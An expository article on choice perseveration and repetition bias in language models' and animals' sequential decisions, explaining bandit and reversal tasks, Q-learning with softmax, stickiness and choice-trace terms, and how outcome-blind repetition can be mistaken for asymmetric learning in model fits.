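# Choice perseveration and repetition bias in language models' sequential decisions

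## Repeated-choice tasks and the learning models fitted to them

Choice perseveration is a tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever their outcomes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied it in people and animals, and researchers now look for it in large language models. A language model that picks the same option ten times in a row may have learned from the results that the option is rewarded, or the option's earlier appearances may by themselves have made it the more likely answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers give the language model a task with known rewards, record each choice and its outcome, and fit a learning model to the record. The learning model is a small set of equations that describes the language model's choices.

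### Bandit and reversal tasks

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, and learns their uncertain rewards from the outcomes. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," a term for a slot machine. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a version with two slot machines and 1,000 choices. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8; otherwise they pay 0. The player does not know these probabilities at the start and sees a result only for the chosen machine, so learning about the other one requires using a trial on it. A player who has found the better machine should keep choosing it even though it pays 0 one time in five on average, so a good learner makes long runs of the same choice.

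*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in general terms as a set of arms, each with its own reward distribution, which may drift over time. On every round the player picks an arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution. The learning model is fitted only to the resulting sequence of actions and rewards.

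How strongly a run of repeated choices suggests perseveration depends on the payoffs. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave language models two versions of a 100-trial bandit. In one, the arms paid with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so settling on the 0.75 arm was sensible. In the other, both arms paid with probability 0.25, so there was no benefit to preferring either.

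A reversal task keeps the two options but changes their payoffs without warning. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for human players in which one of two boxes yields a gold coin 75% of the time, the other never does, and the good box changes sides at unpredictable intervals. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) built a harder version for language models in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. It runs for 250 trials and moves among three hidden states, in which the two options win with probabilities of 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%. The state changes once the player has chosen the designated target option in at least seven of the last ten trials, or after 16 trials if that hasn't happened.

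After a full reversal, a player who keeps choosing the old favourite loses four times in five. Switching at every loss would also be a mistake, because a single loss is weak evidence of a reversal. Several losses together are strong evidence. In an illustrative calculation from these payoffs, two losses in a row have a probability of 0.04 while the option is still good and 0.64 once it has turned bad. The player therefore has to accumulate outcomes rather than react to the latest one.

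### How a language model plays

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. The model uses its context, the text available to it, to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that a value of 0 corresponds to certainty and that less likely tokens have more negative values.

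In these experiments the language model's weights stay fixed throughout the game and it keeps no separate memory of earlier trials, so the experimenter supplies the memory as text. In the bandit task by Wang and colleagues, the instructions describe a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y in search of gold. The prompt then lists every earlier trial, with the planet visited and what the explorer found there, and asks where to go next. It ends with the word "Planet", so that the next token names the choice, and the software limits the answer to one token. A program draws the outcome, adds the new trial to the list, and sends the longer prompt back. By the last trial the context contains 99 such lines.

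Zhang and colleagues summarise the history in JSON, a plain-text data format, and in some conditions let the language model reason at length before it chooses. The tasks also differ in how they handle invalid answers. In the planet bandit, an invalid answer counts as a choice that earned nothing, while in the reversal task the model gets up to five further attempts at the same trial.

In this arrangement, a language model that has chosen "Planet X" nine times sees nine lines of input, each stating the choice and what it earned, whereas a person in the human experiments remembers past choices imperfectly. This difference matters for repetition because the model's next answer can depend on the earnings, on the nine appearances of "Planet X" in the text, or on both.

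### The basic learning model

The usual fitted model has a rule for learning and a rule for choosing. The learning rule keeps a Q-value for each option, a running estimate of what that option pays. After a choice, the model compares the reward r with the Q-value of the chosen option. The difference is the prediction error, and the Q-value moves by a fixed fraction of it:

prediction error = r − Q(chosen)

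new Q(chosen) = Q(chosen) + α × prediction error

The fraction α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. At 0 the Q-value never changes, and at 1 it equals the latest reward. For values in between, the Q-value is a weighted average in which older rewards count less. With α = 0.2, the most recent reward from an option has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128.

In the basic version of Q-learning, the Q-value of an option the player did not choose does not change. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, start instead from a forgetting version, in which the values of unchosen options decay towards zero. The two are easy to confuse because both are called Q-learning, and they can give different learning rates for the same choices.

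The choice rule, known as softmax, turns Q-values into probabilities. For options A and B it is

P(A) = exp(β × Q(A)) / [exp(β × Q(A)) + exp(β × Q(B))]

where β is the inverse temperature, the parameter that sets how strongly differences in Q-value determine choice. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As β grows without limit, the rule approaches greedy choice, which always takes the option with the best results so far.

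Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking the logarithm gives a much simpler expression:

log-odds of A = ln[P(A) / P(B)] = β × [Q(A) − Q(B)]

In a choice between A and B, the log-odds of A are the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. They are 0 when the two are equally likely, positive when A is more likely, and negative when B is. Log-odds are useful because separate influences on a choice add on this scale, but not on the probability scale. The probability of A is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

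A single trial with hypothetical numbers illustrates both rules. Both Q-values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2 and the inverse temperature is 5. The player chooses A and receives a reward of 1.

- The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- The Q-value of A rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.6, while that of B stays at 0.5.
- The log-odds of choosing A again are 5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.5.
- The probability of choosing A again is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62.

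If the reward had been 0, the Q-value of A would have dropped to 0.4 and the probability of repeating it to 0.38. If A is rewarded on ten trials in a row, its Q-value rises to about 0.95 and the probability of choosing it again to about 0.90. A loss on the eleventh trial then lowers that probability only to 0.78. So even this simple learner usually repeats its choice after a single loss if enough wins came before it.

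For a language model, the experimenter can sometimes read the log-odds directly instead of inferring them from many choices. If the log-probabilities of the tokens X and Y are −0.47 and −0.97, the log-odds of X against Y are the difference, 0.50, as in the example. Any probability the model gives to other tokens cancels out.

The fitted inverse temperature, β, differs from a language model's temperature setting, which controls the randomness of sampling, but the setting can affect the fit. Sampling at temperature 2 halves the log-odds between two candidate tokens, so a fit to the resulting choices would tend to give a lower β. Another common setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Wang and colleagues set top-p to 0.5 in two of their four configurations. Although they do not point this out, the definition implies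 that any answer with a probability of 0.5 or more is then always chosen. A mild preference of 0.62 in the token probabilities therefore produces the same choice every time, and the fitted β will be very high even if the language model was close to indifferent.

### Fitting by likelihood

Fitting runs the equations in the other direction. The choices and rewards are known, and the researcher looks for the values of α and β that make those choices most probable. For any candidate pair of values, the fitted model goes through the record trial by trial. It updates its Q-values from the actual choices and outcomes so far, and gives a probability to the choice that came next. Wilson and Collins write the resulting score as a sum of logarithms:

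log-likelihood = sum over trials of ln P(choice on that trial, given all earlier choices and rewards)

In the worked example, a second choice of A would add ln 0.62, or −0.47, to the score, and a switch to B would add −0.97. Guessing at random between two options adds −0.69 per trial. The best-fitting parameters give the highest total score.

Suppose that all ten identical choices were rewarded and that the starting values are again 0.5. In a calculation made for this example, the learner with α = 0.2 and β = 5 gives the nine repetitions after the first choice a joint probability of 0.14. Raising β to 20 increases this to 0.85. The likelihood keeps rising with β, so the estimate ends up at whatever upper limit the researcher set. A rule that ignores rewards and repeats the last choice with probability 0.9 gives 0.39, between the two learners. A run of rewarded repeats is therefore compatible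 with fast learning, with very deterministic choice and with no learning at all. Only records in which outcomes differ and the player sometimes switches can distinguish these explanations.

Even then, a change in α can partly offset a change in β. After one reward from equal starting values, the log-odds depend on the product of the two, so a learning rate of 0.5 with an inverse temperature of 2 predicts the same choice probability, 0.62, as the pair in the example. A second reward raises the log-odds to 0.75 for this pair and 0.90 for the example pair, but the difference is small and takes many trials to detect. Zhu and colleagues show that the fitting problem is not convex, so a search for the best pair can stop at a local optimum. Wilson and Collins advise starting the search from many different points.

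A single run may contain too few informative choices to pin down its parameters, so many studies fit a hierarchical model. Each run has its own learning rate and inverse temperature, which are assumed to come from a group distribution estimated at the same time. This pulls poorly determined estimates towards the group average. Zhang and colleagues choose this approach because it can give more robust estimates than conventional maximum likelihood.

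### What an estimate describes

The standard check on a fit is parameter recovery, which means simulating players with known parameters, fitting the model to their choices, and comparing the fitted values with the true ones. When Wilson and Collins did this with 1,000 simulated players of the 0.2/0.8 bandit, the values agreed fairly well, and best for inverse temperatures (β) between 1 and 10. Very high values of β produce nearly the same choices, so they are hard to tell apart from the data. This is the best case for recovery, because the fitted equations are the ones that generated the choices. Researchers can't be sure that this is true when they fit the model to a person's choices, and they can be even less sure with a language model's.

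In another simulation, they gave the players a side bias, a constant preference for the left-hand option on top of what the players had learned, and fitted the data with and without a bias term. Without the term, the fit recovered both the learning rate and the inverse temperature less accurately, even though the bias was separate from both, because the model could account for the preference only through those two parameters.

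A plausible estimate also doesn't mean that the player has the corresponding component. Zhang and colleagues fitted softmax models to choices by ε-greedy, an algorithm that picks the arm with the best average so far except on a fixed share of trials, when it picks at random. ε-greedy has no inverse temperature, but the fit still returned an estimate of one, which fell steadily as the share of random choices rose. Zhang and colleagues call this a projection, meaning that the fit finds the point in the model's parameter space closest to the observed choices. The estimates are informative about behaviour and can reasonably be used to compare players on the same task, but they are weak evidence about the mechanism.

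Comparisons across tasks are riskier. Eckstein and colleagues had the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, do three learning tasks in one session, and fitted each task's data with the model that described them best. The average learning rate for positive outcomes was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the reversal task. A learning rate therefore depends on the task and the fitted model as well as the person, and cannot be read as a fixed personal trait.

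Wang and colleagues apply the same caution to their reversal fits, whose parameters they call "model-implied process descriptors". They write that the inverse temperature "absorbs whatever produces consistent choices after accounting for value learning", and name value-independent repetition as one candidate. It is a likely one because, in the basic model, an earlier choice can affect the next only through the reward it brought. If a language model chooses Planet X partly because "Planet X" already appears many times in its context, the basic model has no term for that, and the effect will show up in the fitted learning rate, the inverse temperature or both.

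## Choice perseveration and the terms that represent it

Perseveration is a tendency to repeat past choices that remains when the outcomes are held the same. For example, suppose two players have the same information about what options A and B pay, but one has chosen A more often. If that player is more likely to choose A next, the difference is perseveration. The opposite tendency, in which each choice makes the same choice less likely next time, is called alternation, and the same equations represent it with a negative number.

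People and animals systematically repeat or alternate their choices even when successive choices should be unrelated, which researchers have known for at least a century (Urai and Donner, 2022, *Individual choice repetition biases arise from persistent dynamics in parietal cortex*). Models of learning from reward took longer to include this tendency. In *Dynamic response-by-response models of matching behavior in rhesus monkeys*, Lau and Glimcher (2005) studied two monkeys choosing between options whose relative payoffs changed from block to block without a signal, and tried to predict each choice from earlier rewards and choices. Recent rewards had a stronger influence than older ones, as a learning model would predict. But the model also needed the monkeys' own past choices to reproduce their steady behaviour, their adjustment to a new block and the pattern from one response to the next.

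Later studies write this kind of model as a regression on the log-odds:

log-odds of A = sum over past trials of { a × [reward from A − reward from B] + b × [A chosen − B chosen] } + constant

Here "A chosen" is 1 if the player took A on that trial and 0 otherwise, and each step into the past has its own weights a and b. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*, a study of patients with brain damage, includes the previous five trials, and *Role of dopamine D2 receptors in optimizing choice strategy*, a study of mice, includes the previous ten. The b weights give the effect of past choices when rewards are held fixed, which is perseveration in its most general form. Learning models usually replace the b weights with one or two parameters.

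### The stickiness term and the choice trace

The simplest addition to the choice rule is a stickiness term, a bonus κ for the option chosen on the immediately preceding trial:

log-odds of A = β × [Q(A) − Q(B)] + κ × [last(A) − last(B)]

where last(A) is 1 if the player has just chosen A and 0 otherwise. With two options the term adds κ after a choice of A and subtracts it after a choice of B, whatever that choice earned.

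Metha, Brian and colleagues (2020), in *Separating Probability and Reversal Learning in a Novel Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task*, fitted such a term to the choices of mice that pressed one of two levers for a sweet drink. The average bonus was 0.744, which gives a 0.68 probability of repeating a press when the levers have equal value. (Their printed formula has the sign reversed, but by their description a positive value means a tendency to repeat.) Metha and colleagues do not compare this bonus with the effect of an outcome, but their other averages make that possible. The learning rates were only 0.009 after better-than-expected outcomes and 0.028 after worse ones, with an inverse temperature of 3.275, so a single outcome shifted the log-odds by less than 0.1. On the next trial, the bonus for having pressed a lever therefore shifted the log-odds at least eight times as much as the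 outcome of that press did.

A much larger human dataset gives a clearer idea of how much a one-trial term leaves out. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues had 862 people choose among four options with drifting rewards. Their best hand-built learning model included a one-trial bonus and predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, against 25% by chance. Replacing its equations with small neural networks, which could learn any update rule from the same inputs, raised this only to 60.8%. A recurrent neural network with a flexible memory of the whole sequence reached 68.3%. Some of that gap may come from choices further back than the last one, but the recurrent network could also use rewards more flexibly, so the gap does not measure perseveration.

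A choice trace extends the bonus over many trials. Each option has a number C, which moves toward 1 when the player chooses the option and toward 0 when the player chooses another. Sugawara and Katahira (2022), in *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, use this form:

new C(chosen) = C(chosen) + τ × [1 − C(chosen)]

new C(other) = (1 − τ) × C(other)

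log-odds of A = β × [Q(A) − Q(B)] + φ × [C(A) − C(B)]

The rate τ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the trace builds up and fades. The weight φ determines how strongly the trace affects choice. Neither update includes reward.

For example, if τ = 0.3, φ = 1.5 and both traces start at zero, three choices of A in a row raise its trace to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.657, while the trace of B stays at zero. The log-odds of A rise by 1.5 × 0.657, or about 0.99, so a player who sees no difference in value chooses A again with a probability of 0.73. If the player then chooses B once, the trace of A falls to 0.46 and that of B rises to 0.3. The perseveration term still favours A, by 0.24, whereas a stickiness term would have switched fully to B.

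The trace also implies a particular pattern of b weights in the regression. A choice made j trials ago has a weight of φ × τ × (1 − τ)^(j−1), which in the example gives 0.45 for the last choice, 0.32 for the one before it and 0.22 for the one before that. At τ = 1, only the last choice counts, and the trace becomes a stickiness term with κ = φ. For any smaller τ, the bonus approaches its maximum of φ only after a long run of the same choice, so for a player who has repeated once or twice, a φ of 1.5 has a weaker effect than a κ of 1.5.

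Any starting value that the options share cancels out in the difference between their traces. *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* starts both traces at 0.5. After three choices of A with τ = 0.3, the traces would be 0.83 and 0.17, and the difference is again 0.657.

### Inside or outside the inverse-temperature bracket

In these equations κ and φ stand outside the bracket that β multiplies, so they are already in units of log-odds. A modeller can also add the bonus to the Q-value first, inside the bracket:

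log-odds of A = β × { Q(A) − Q(B) + κ′ × [last(A) − last(B)] }

Multiplying out turns the bonus into β × κ′. The two forms predict the same choices when κ equals this product, but the inside value κ′, unlike κ, is in units of reward. It is the extra reward that would influence the choice as much as having just chosen the option. For the mice, κ′ is 0.744 / 3.275, or 0.23, so the last-pressed lever had an advantage equivalent to about a quarter of a drink.

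Inside values therefore aren't comparable between players with different inverse temperatures. For example, a κ′ of 0.2 would add 0.4 to the log-odds of repeating for a player with β = 2, and 4 for a player with β = 20. Between two equally good options, the first player would repeat with a probability of 0.60 and the second with a probability of 0.98. This complicates comparisons between people and language models, because sampling settings such as a low top-p can push a language model's fitted β very high. The inside value also depends on the units of reward. If an experimenter counts each win as 100 points instead of 1, κ′ becomes 100 times larger for the same behaviour, while κ doesn't change.

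| Perseveration term | What it adds to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Stickiness, outside the bracket | κ |
| Stickiness, inside the bracket | β × κ′ |
| Trace, outside, after n repeats from zero | φ × [1 − (1 − τ)^n] |
| Trace, inside, after n repeats from zero | β × φ′ × [1 − (1 − τ)^n] |

Researchers should do the conversion separately for each run, or for each sample from a hierarchical fit, before averaging. Suppose one run has β = 2 and κ′ = 0.5 and another has β = 20 and κ′ = 0.05. Both have a bonus of 1 on the log-odds scale, but multiplying the average β by the average κ′ gives about 3, three times the true value for either run.

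Another weakness of the inside form appears when a player ignores rewards. A player who repeats the last choice with probability 0.9 regardless of reward has β = 0 and κ = 2.2 in the outside form. In the inside form, setting β to zero also removes the repetition bonus, so the fit can only approach this behaviour with a very small β and a very large κ′.

Notation hides some of these differences. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* calls its choice trace a "choice kernel" and multiplies it by a separate inverse temperature, which plays the role of φ. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* has no inverse temperature and adds reward and choice terms that are already in log-odds.

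### Stay rates after wins and losses

A player who follows win-stay/lose-shift also repeats choices, but does so because of their outcomes. In its simplest form, the player repeats a choice after a win with some high probability and abandons it after a loss with the same probability. This is learning, although with a memory of only one trial. To separate it from perseveration, one can count how often the player repeats after each outcome, convert the two stay rates to log-odds, and take their mean and half their difference:

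mean log-odds of staying = ½ × [log-odds after a win + log-odds after a loss]

outcome effect = ½ × [log-odds after a win − log-odds after a loss]

A player who repeats 97% of choices after wins and 95% after losses has log-odds of repeating of 3.48 and 2.94. Their mean is 3.2 and the outcome effect, half their difference, is 0.27, so nearly all the repetition is independent of the last result. A player with rates of 95% and 5% has a mean of 0 and an outcome effect of 2.9, which is almost pure win-stay/lose-shift. The two players have similar win-stay rates, 97% and 95%, so a high win-stay rate alone does little to distinguish these patterns.

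Rates close to 100% also need many trials. If the first player's rates came from 100 wins and 100 losses, they would be based on only three switches after wins and five after losses. The standard error of the outcome effect would be about 0.37, larger than the effect itself, although the mean of 3.2 would still be far from zero. A rate of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so analysts usually add 0.5 to the counts of both stays and switches.

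The weight b on the last choice depends on how the regression codes wins and losses. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, b measures the tendency to repeat a choice after a loss. For the win-stay/lose-shift player it would be −2.9, which looks like a strong tendency to alternate. If a loss counts as −1 instead, b is 0. The meaning of "with outcomes held fixed" therefore depends on what counts as a neutral outcome, and a negative choice weight from a regression with 0/1 rewards is not by itself evidence of alternation.

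The mean log-odds of staying accounts for only the previous trial's outcome. The simple learner of the previous section has no perseveration term, but after ten wins on A its stay rates are 91% if the next trial is a win and 78% if it is a loss, for a mean of 1.8 and an outcome effect of 0.5. The older wins, stored in the Q-value, raise both rates. A high mean shows that the latest outcome matters little, but a model or an experiment is needed to determine whether earlier outcomes are responsible.

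### Other sources of long runs

A player may prefer one label or position regardless of its earlier choices, and this fixed preference adds a constant to the log-odds of that option. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* models rats' choices with one term for perseveration, which depends on recent choices, and another for a constant side bias. Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, similarly separate people's bias toward an action from the effect of their previous actions. *Rooted in Choice* describes individual choice biases that were stable when researchers measured them months apart, without feedback.

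Splitting the stay rate by option separates perseveration from preference. A player who picks A on 90% of trials, each time independently of the last, repeats the previous choice on 82% of trials without perseverating. The player's stay rate is 90% after A and 10% after B. The mean of the two log-odds, which measures perseveration, is therefore 0, and half their difference, which measures preference for A, is 2.2. A perseverating player with the same overall stay rate but no preference would have a stay rate of 82% after either option. The experimenter can also break the link between an option and its position. Sugawara and Katahira placed their options at random on the left or right of the screen, so participants who kept choosing the same option often had to switch sides.

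Frequency bias, in which a player chooses the action that occurs most often in the context even when its rewards were low, is closer to perseveration. It also ignores outcomes, and it meets the definition of perseveration if the actions counted are the player's own choices. It differs from a stickiness term or a choice trace in how much weight it gives to recent choices. Suppose the record shows A six times and then B twice. Frequency bias favours A, and a stickiness term favours B. A trace with τ = 0.3 slightly favours B, while one with τ = 0.1 favours A. As τ approaches zero, the trace becomes proportional to a plain count, so a slow trace is hard to tell apart from a frequency bias. But a frequency bias could also respond to actions the player never chose, such as those in examples in the instructions.

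Greedy choice can produce longer runs than any of these, even though it depends entirely on outcomes. If a greedy player tries B once and loses, then wins at least once with A, the average for B is zero and the average for A stays above zero, so the player never returns to B. From then on, the stay rate is 100% after both wins and losses, the same as in an extreme case of perseveration. A history in which the most-chosen option has the worse record would distinguish the two, because only the greedy player would switch.

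### Why a player might perseverate

The oldest explanation is that doing something strengthens the tendency to do it. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, proposed this in 1911 as the "law of exercise", alongside a "law of effect" for actions that bring satisfaction. A related idea is that choosing something makes people like it more. Sugawara and Katahira tested this with 148 people who chose between animated characters for 40 trials per pair. In one pair, the character that a participant chose first went on to react positively only 10% of the time, against 50% for the other. Some participants still chose it on more than half the trials. Their fitted φ was higher, as expected, since the researchers had grouped them by their choices. The ratings are better evidence, because only this group found the unresponsive character more attractive after the task than before. If repetition raises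 an option's value in this way, the separation between Q-values and choice traces is only an approximation.

Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist, proposed a different account in 2020, in which perseveration is the price of a simple policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, where a state is the situation the player faces, such as the picture on the screen. As Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, define it, policy complexity is the mutual information between states and actions, the average number of bits about the state that the action reveals:

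complexity = sum over states and actions of P(state) × P(action | state) × log [P(action | state) / P(action)]

Pressing a different key for each of two equally common pictures has a complexity of 1 bit, and pressing the same key for both has a complexity of zero. If the best policy requires more bits than a player can use, the player must give up some reward and uses similar actions across states.

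Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, give the best policy under such a limit. For two actions it reduces to

log-odds of A = β × [Q(A) − Q(B)] + ln [P(A) / P(B)]

where the Q-values are those for the current state and P(A) is the overall frequency of A across states. The second term is a bonus for habitual actions, and it stands outside the bracket. A player who chooses A 80% of the time overall has a bonus of 1.4 for A in every state. Less capacity means a lower β, so values count for less and the bonus dominates.

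Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 people who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one condition, a single key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. Both keys were always rewarded, but people preferred the shared one. When the time limit fell from two seconds to one, they also pressed the most common key more often where it was wrong. The effects were modest, about a third of a standard deviation. A choice trace that ignored the pictures would also produce the preference for the shared key, and the standard learning model in the comparison had no choice term. The effect of time pressure supports the compression account more specifically, since a trace with fixed parameters would not explain it.

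The theory needs adjustment before it applies to an ordinary bandit. With only one state, every policy has zero complexity, so a limit on complexity gives no reason to repeat. One would have to treat the history of play as the state. A player with little capacity would then respond weakly to the details of the history and fall back on the usual action. This follows from the formula, but Lai and Gershman's experiments do not test it.

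Whether repetition helps the player depends on the environment. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) let 1,000 simulated players evolve over 200 generations. Each player had a learning rate for good outcomes, another for bad ones, an inverse temperature, and the τ and φ of a choice trace. After 160 trials of a two-option bandit, the simulation removed the 5% who had chosen the better option least often and duplicated the top 5%. The table gives the average φ that evolved when payoffs were stable within each learning period.

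| Stable environment | Average φ |
|---|---|
| Easy: options pay 95% and 5% of the time | 3.97 |
| Hard: 55% and 45% | −4.29 |
| Long: 80 trials to learn each pair | 3.64 |
| Short: 5 trials to learn each pair | −1.47 |

Hoxha and colleagues explain that perseveration helps once the player has found the better option, because it prevents a switch after an unlucky loss. Before then, it can keep the player choosing the worse option. Even in stable environments, perseveration did not evolve reliably. With payoffs of 75% and 25%, a positive φ evolved in every run when all the parameters started at zero, but in none when the players already learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones. This learning-rate asymmetry also produces repetition, so perseveration seems to have added no further benefit. The version published in *PNAS* in September 2025 also concludes that perseveration is less robust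 than the asymmetry.

Perseveration never evolved in the nine environments where the payoffs reversed, and every simulation run there ended with a negative φ. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that a growing urge to switch helps a player anticipate the reversal. Their results fit this explanation best when reversals came on a fixed schedule. With seven reversals, the average φ was −17.0 on a fixed schedule and −4.4 when a reversal could come on any trial. Anticipation cannot explain the −4.4, because a reversal was then no more likely after a long run of trials than after a short one.

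## How outcome-blind repetition passes for learning

Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones makes a player repeat choices, as it did in the simulations by Hoxha and colleagues, so perseveration can be mistaken for this asymmetry when a model is fitted. If the model has no perseveration term, maximum likelihood fitting shifts the learning rates and inverse temperature to make the observed repeats more probable, and the estimates no longer describe how the player learns. The researcher then reports an unusual way of learning in a player who learns normally or does not learn at all.

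The parameter estimates that shift depend on the fitted model's parameters. If the model has separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, the fit can raise one and lower the other. If it has a single learning rate, the fit tends to lower that rate and raise the inverse temperature.

### Where a Q-value settles

A model with a learning-rate asymmetry uses the rate a+ when an outcome is better than the current Q-value and the rate a− when it is worse. Psychologists call the pattern positivity bias when a+ is the larger of the two. Consider an option that yields a good outcome r+ with probability p and a bad outcome r− otherwise, and suppose the player keeps choosing it. Its Q-value then changes on average by

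average change = p × a+ × (r+ − Q) + (1 − p) × a− × (r− − Q)

The Q-value stops drifting where this average is zero. Solving for Q gives

settling value = [p × a+ × r+ + (1 − p) × a− × r−] / [p × a+ + (1 − p) × a−]

The Q-value settles at the option's true average payoff only when the two rates are equal, because they then cancel. Suppose the outcomes are 1 and 0, p = 0.5, a+ = 0.4 and a− = 0.1. The Q-value then settles at 0.2 / 0.25, or 0.8, although the option's average payoff is 0.5. At 0.8, a win raises the Q-value by 0.4 × 0.2 and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × 0.8. Both steps are 0.08, and they balance because wins and losses are equally common.

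If the other option's Q-value is still 0.5, the chosen option has a lead of 0.3 that its payoffs do not justify. At an inverse temperature of 5, this lead adds 1.5 to the log-odds of repeating the choice, the same amount as a constant stickiness bonus of 1.5.

Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same kind of settling value, which they call a stochastic fixed point, following earlier work by Cazé and van der Meer. For an option that the player always chooses, and that gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, their formula is b × p / (b × p + 1 − p), where b is the ratio of the two learning rates. A ratio of 4 and p = 0.5 again give 0.8. Only the ratio matters, so rates of 0.04 and 0.01 also give 0.8. In one of their simulations, an option gave a reward 65% of the time. With rates of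 0.35 and 0.15, its estimated value rose close to 0.8, while a learner with equal rates arrived at about 0.65.

A calculation for a hypothetical player shows why maximum likelihood fitting would produce such rates. The player ignores rewards and repeats its last choice with log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82, and the chosen option gives a reward half the time. In the fitted model, the inverse temperature is 5, the chosen option's value has settled, and the other option's value is 0.5.

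| Rule used to predict the next choice | Chance of repeating after a win | After a loss | Average log-likelihood per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own rule | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.48 |
| Unequal rates, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.49 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Equal rates, 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.74 |

Over 100 such trials, the unequal rates score about 25 log units better than the equal ones and only about one unit worse than the rule that generated the choices. A researcher who compared only the two learning models would find strong statistical evidence for positivity bias in a player whose choices do not depend on rewards.

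### Limits of the imitation

The lead created by unequal learning rates varies with the option's win probability, whereas a real stickiness bonus is constant. The next table repeats the calculation for other win probabilities, again with learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 5.

| Win probability | Settling value | Added log-odds, compared with equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
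| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.4 |

Outcome-blind repetition imitates learning best for options that are rewarded between a quarter and half of the time. It fails for an option that is always rewarded, because the Q-value then approaches 1 at any learning rate.

The lead also takes time to build up. Each choice moves the Q-value, on average, a fraction p × a+ + (1 − p) × a− of the remaining distance to its settling value. In the example this fraction is 0.25, so four choices cover about two thirds of the distance. Dividing both rates by ten would make the predicted choices depend much less on the latest outcome, as they should for a player who ignores outcomes, but four choices would cover only a tenth of the distance. The fitted rates are therefore a compromise between building up the lead quickly and reacting little to single wins and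 losses.

The lead disappears if the player later tries the other option often enough for its Q-value to climb towards 0.8 as well. The imitation is therefore easier in tasks that keep introducing new pairs of options than in one long game with the same two.

### When the player sees both outcomes

Some experiments also show the outcome the unchosen option would have given. Models for this design can have four learning rates, one each for wins and losses on the chosen and unchosen options. In this literature, confirmation bias means that the rates are higher for wins on the chosen option and losses on the unchosen one, the outcomes that support the choice.

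This arrangement imitates perseveration much more closely. Suppose both options pay half the time, the two supporting rates are 0.4 and the other two are 0.1. The chosen option still moves towards 0.8, but the unchosen one now moves towards 0.2, and each covers on average a quarter of its remaining distance on every trial. The choice trace moves in the same way, but towards 1 and 0. For a player whose choices do not depend on outcomes, the average Q-value of each option is therefore

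average Q = 0.2 + 0.6 × C

where C is a choice trace with τ = 0.25. At an inverse temperature of 5, the difference in average Q-values contributes 3 × [C(A) − C(B)] to the log-odds, which is exactly the perseveration term with φ = 3. This derivation is an illustration and does not come from the studies discussed here, but it explains a regularity in their results, which is that false asymmetries are larger when players see both outcomes. All that then separates biased learning from perseveration is how the Q-values fluctuate around their averages with the actual wins and losses.

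### Slow learning and a high inverse temperature

A model without an asymmetry can also imitate repetition, by learning so slowly that an early lead survives. Suppose an option starts at 0.5 and wins five times. With a learning rate of 0.5, its Q-value reaches 0.98, but a single loss then takes it below 0.5, however many wins came before. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Q-value reaches only 0.70 but stays above 0.5 through three consecutive losses. A slow learner can keep preferring the option after losses that would make a fast learner switch.

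However, the slow learner's leads are small. After the first loss, the option's value is only 0.13 above that of a rival at 0.5. Log-odds of 1.5 would require an inverse temperature of about 11, so lowering the learning rate in a fit favors raising the inverse temperature as well.

The fitted inverse temperature can also rise without any change in the learning rate when one option is clearly and steadily better. Suppose the Q-values have settled at 0.8 and 0.2, the player has an inverse temperature of 5, and a perseveration bonus of 1.5 favours the better option because the player nearly always chooses it. The log-odds of choosing that option are 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 1.5 = 4.5. A model without the bonus needs an inverse temperature of 7.5 to give the same log-odds.

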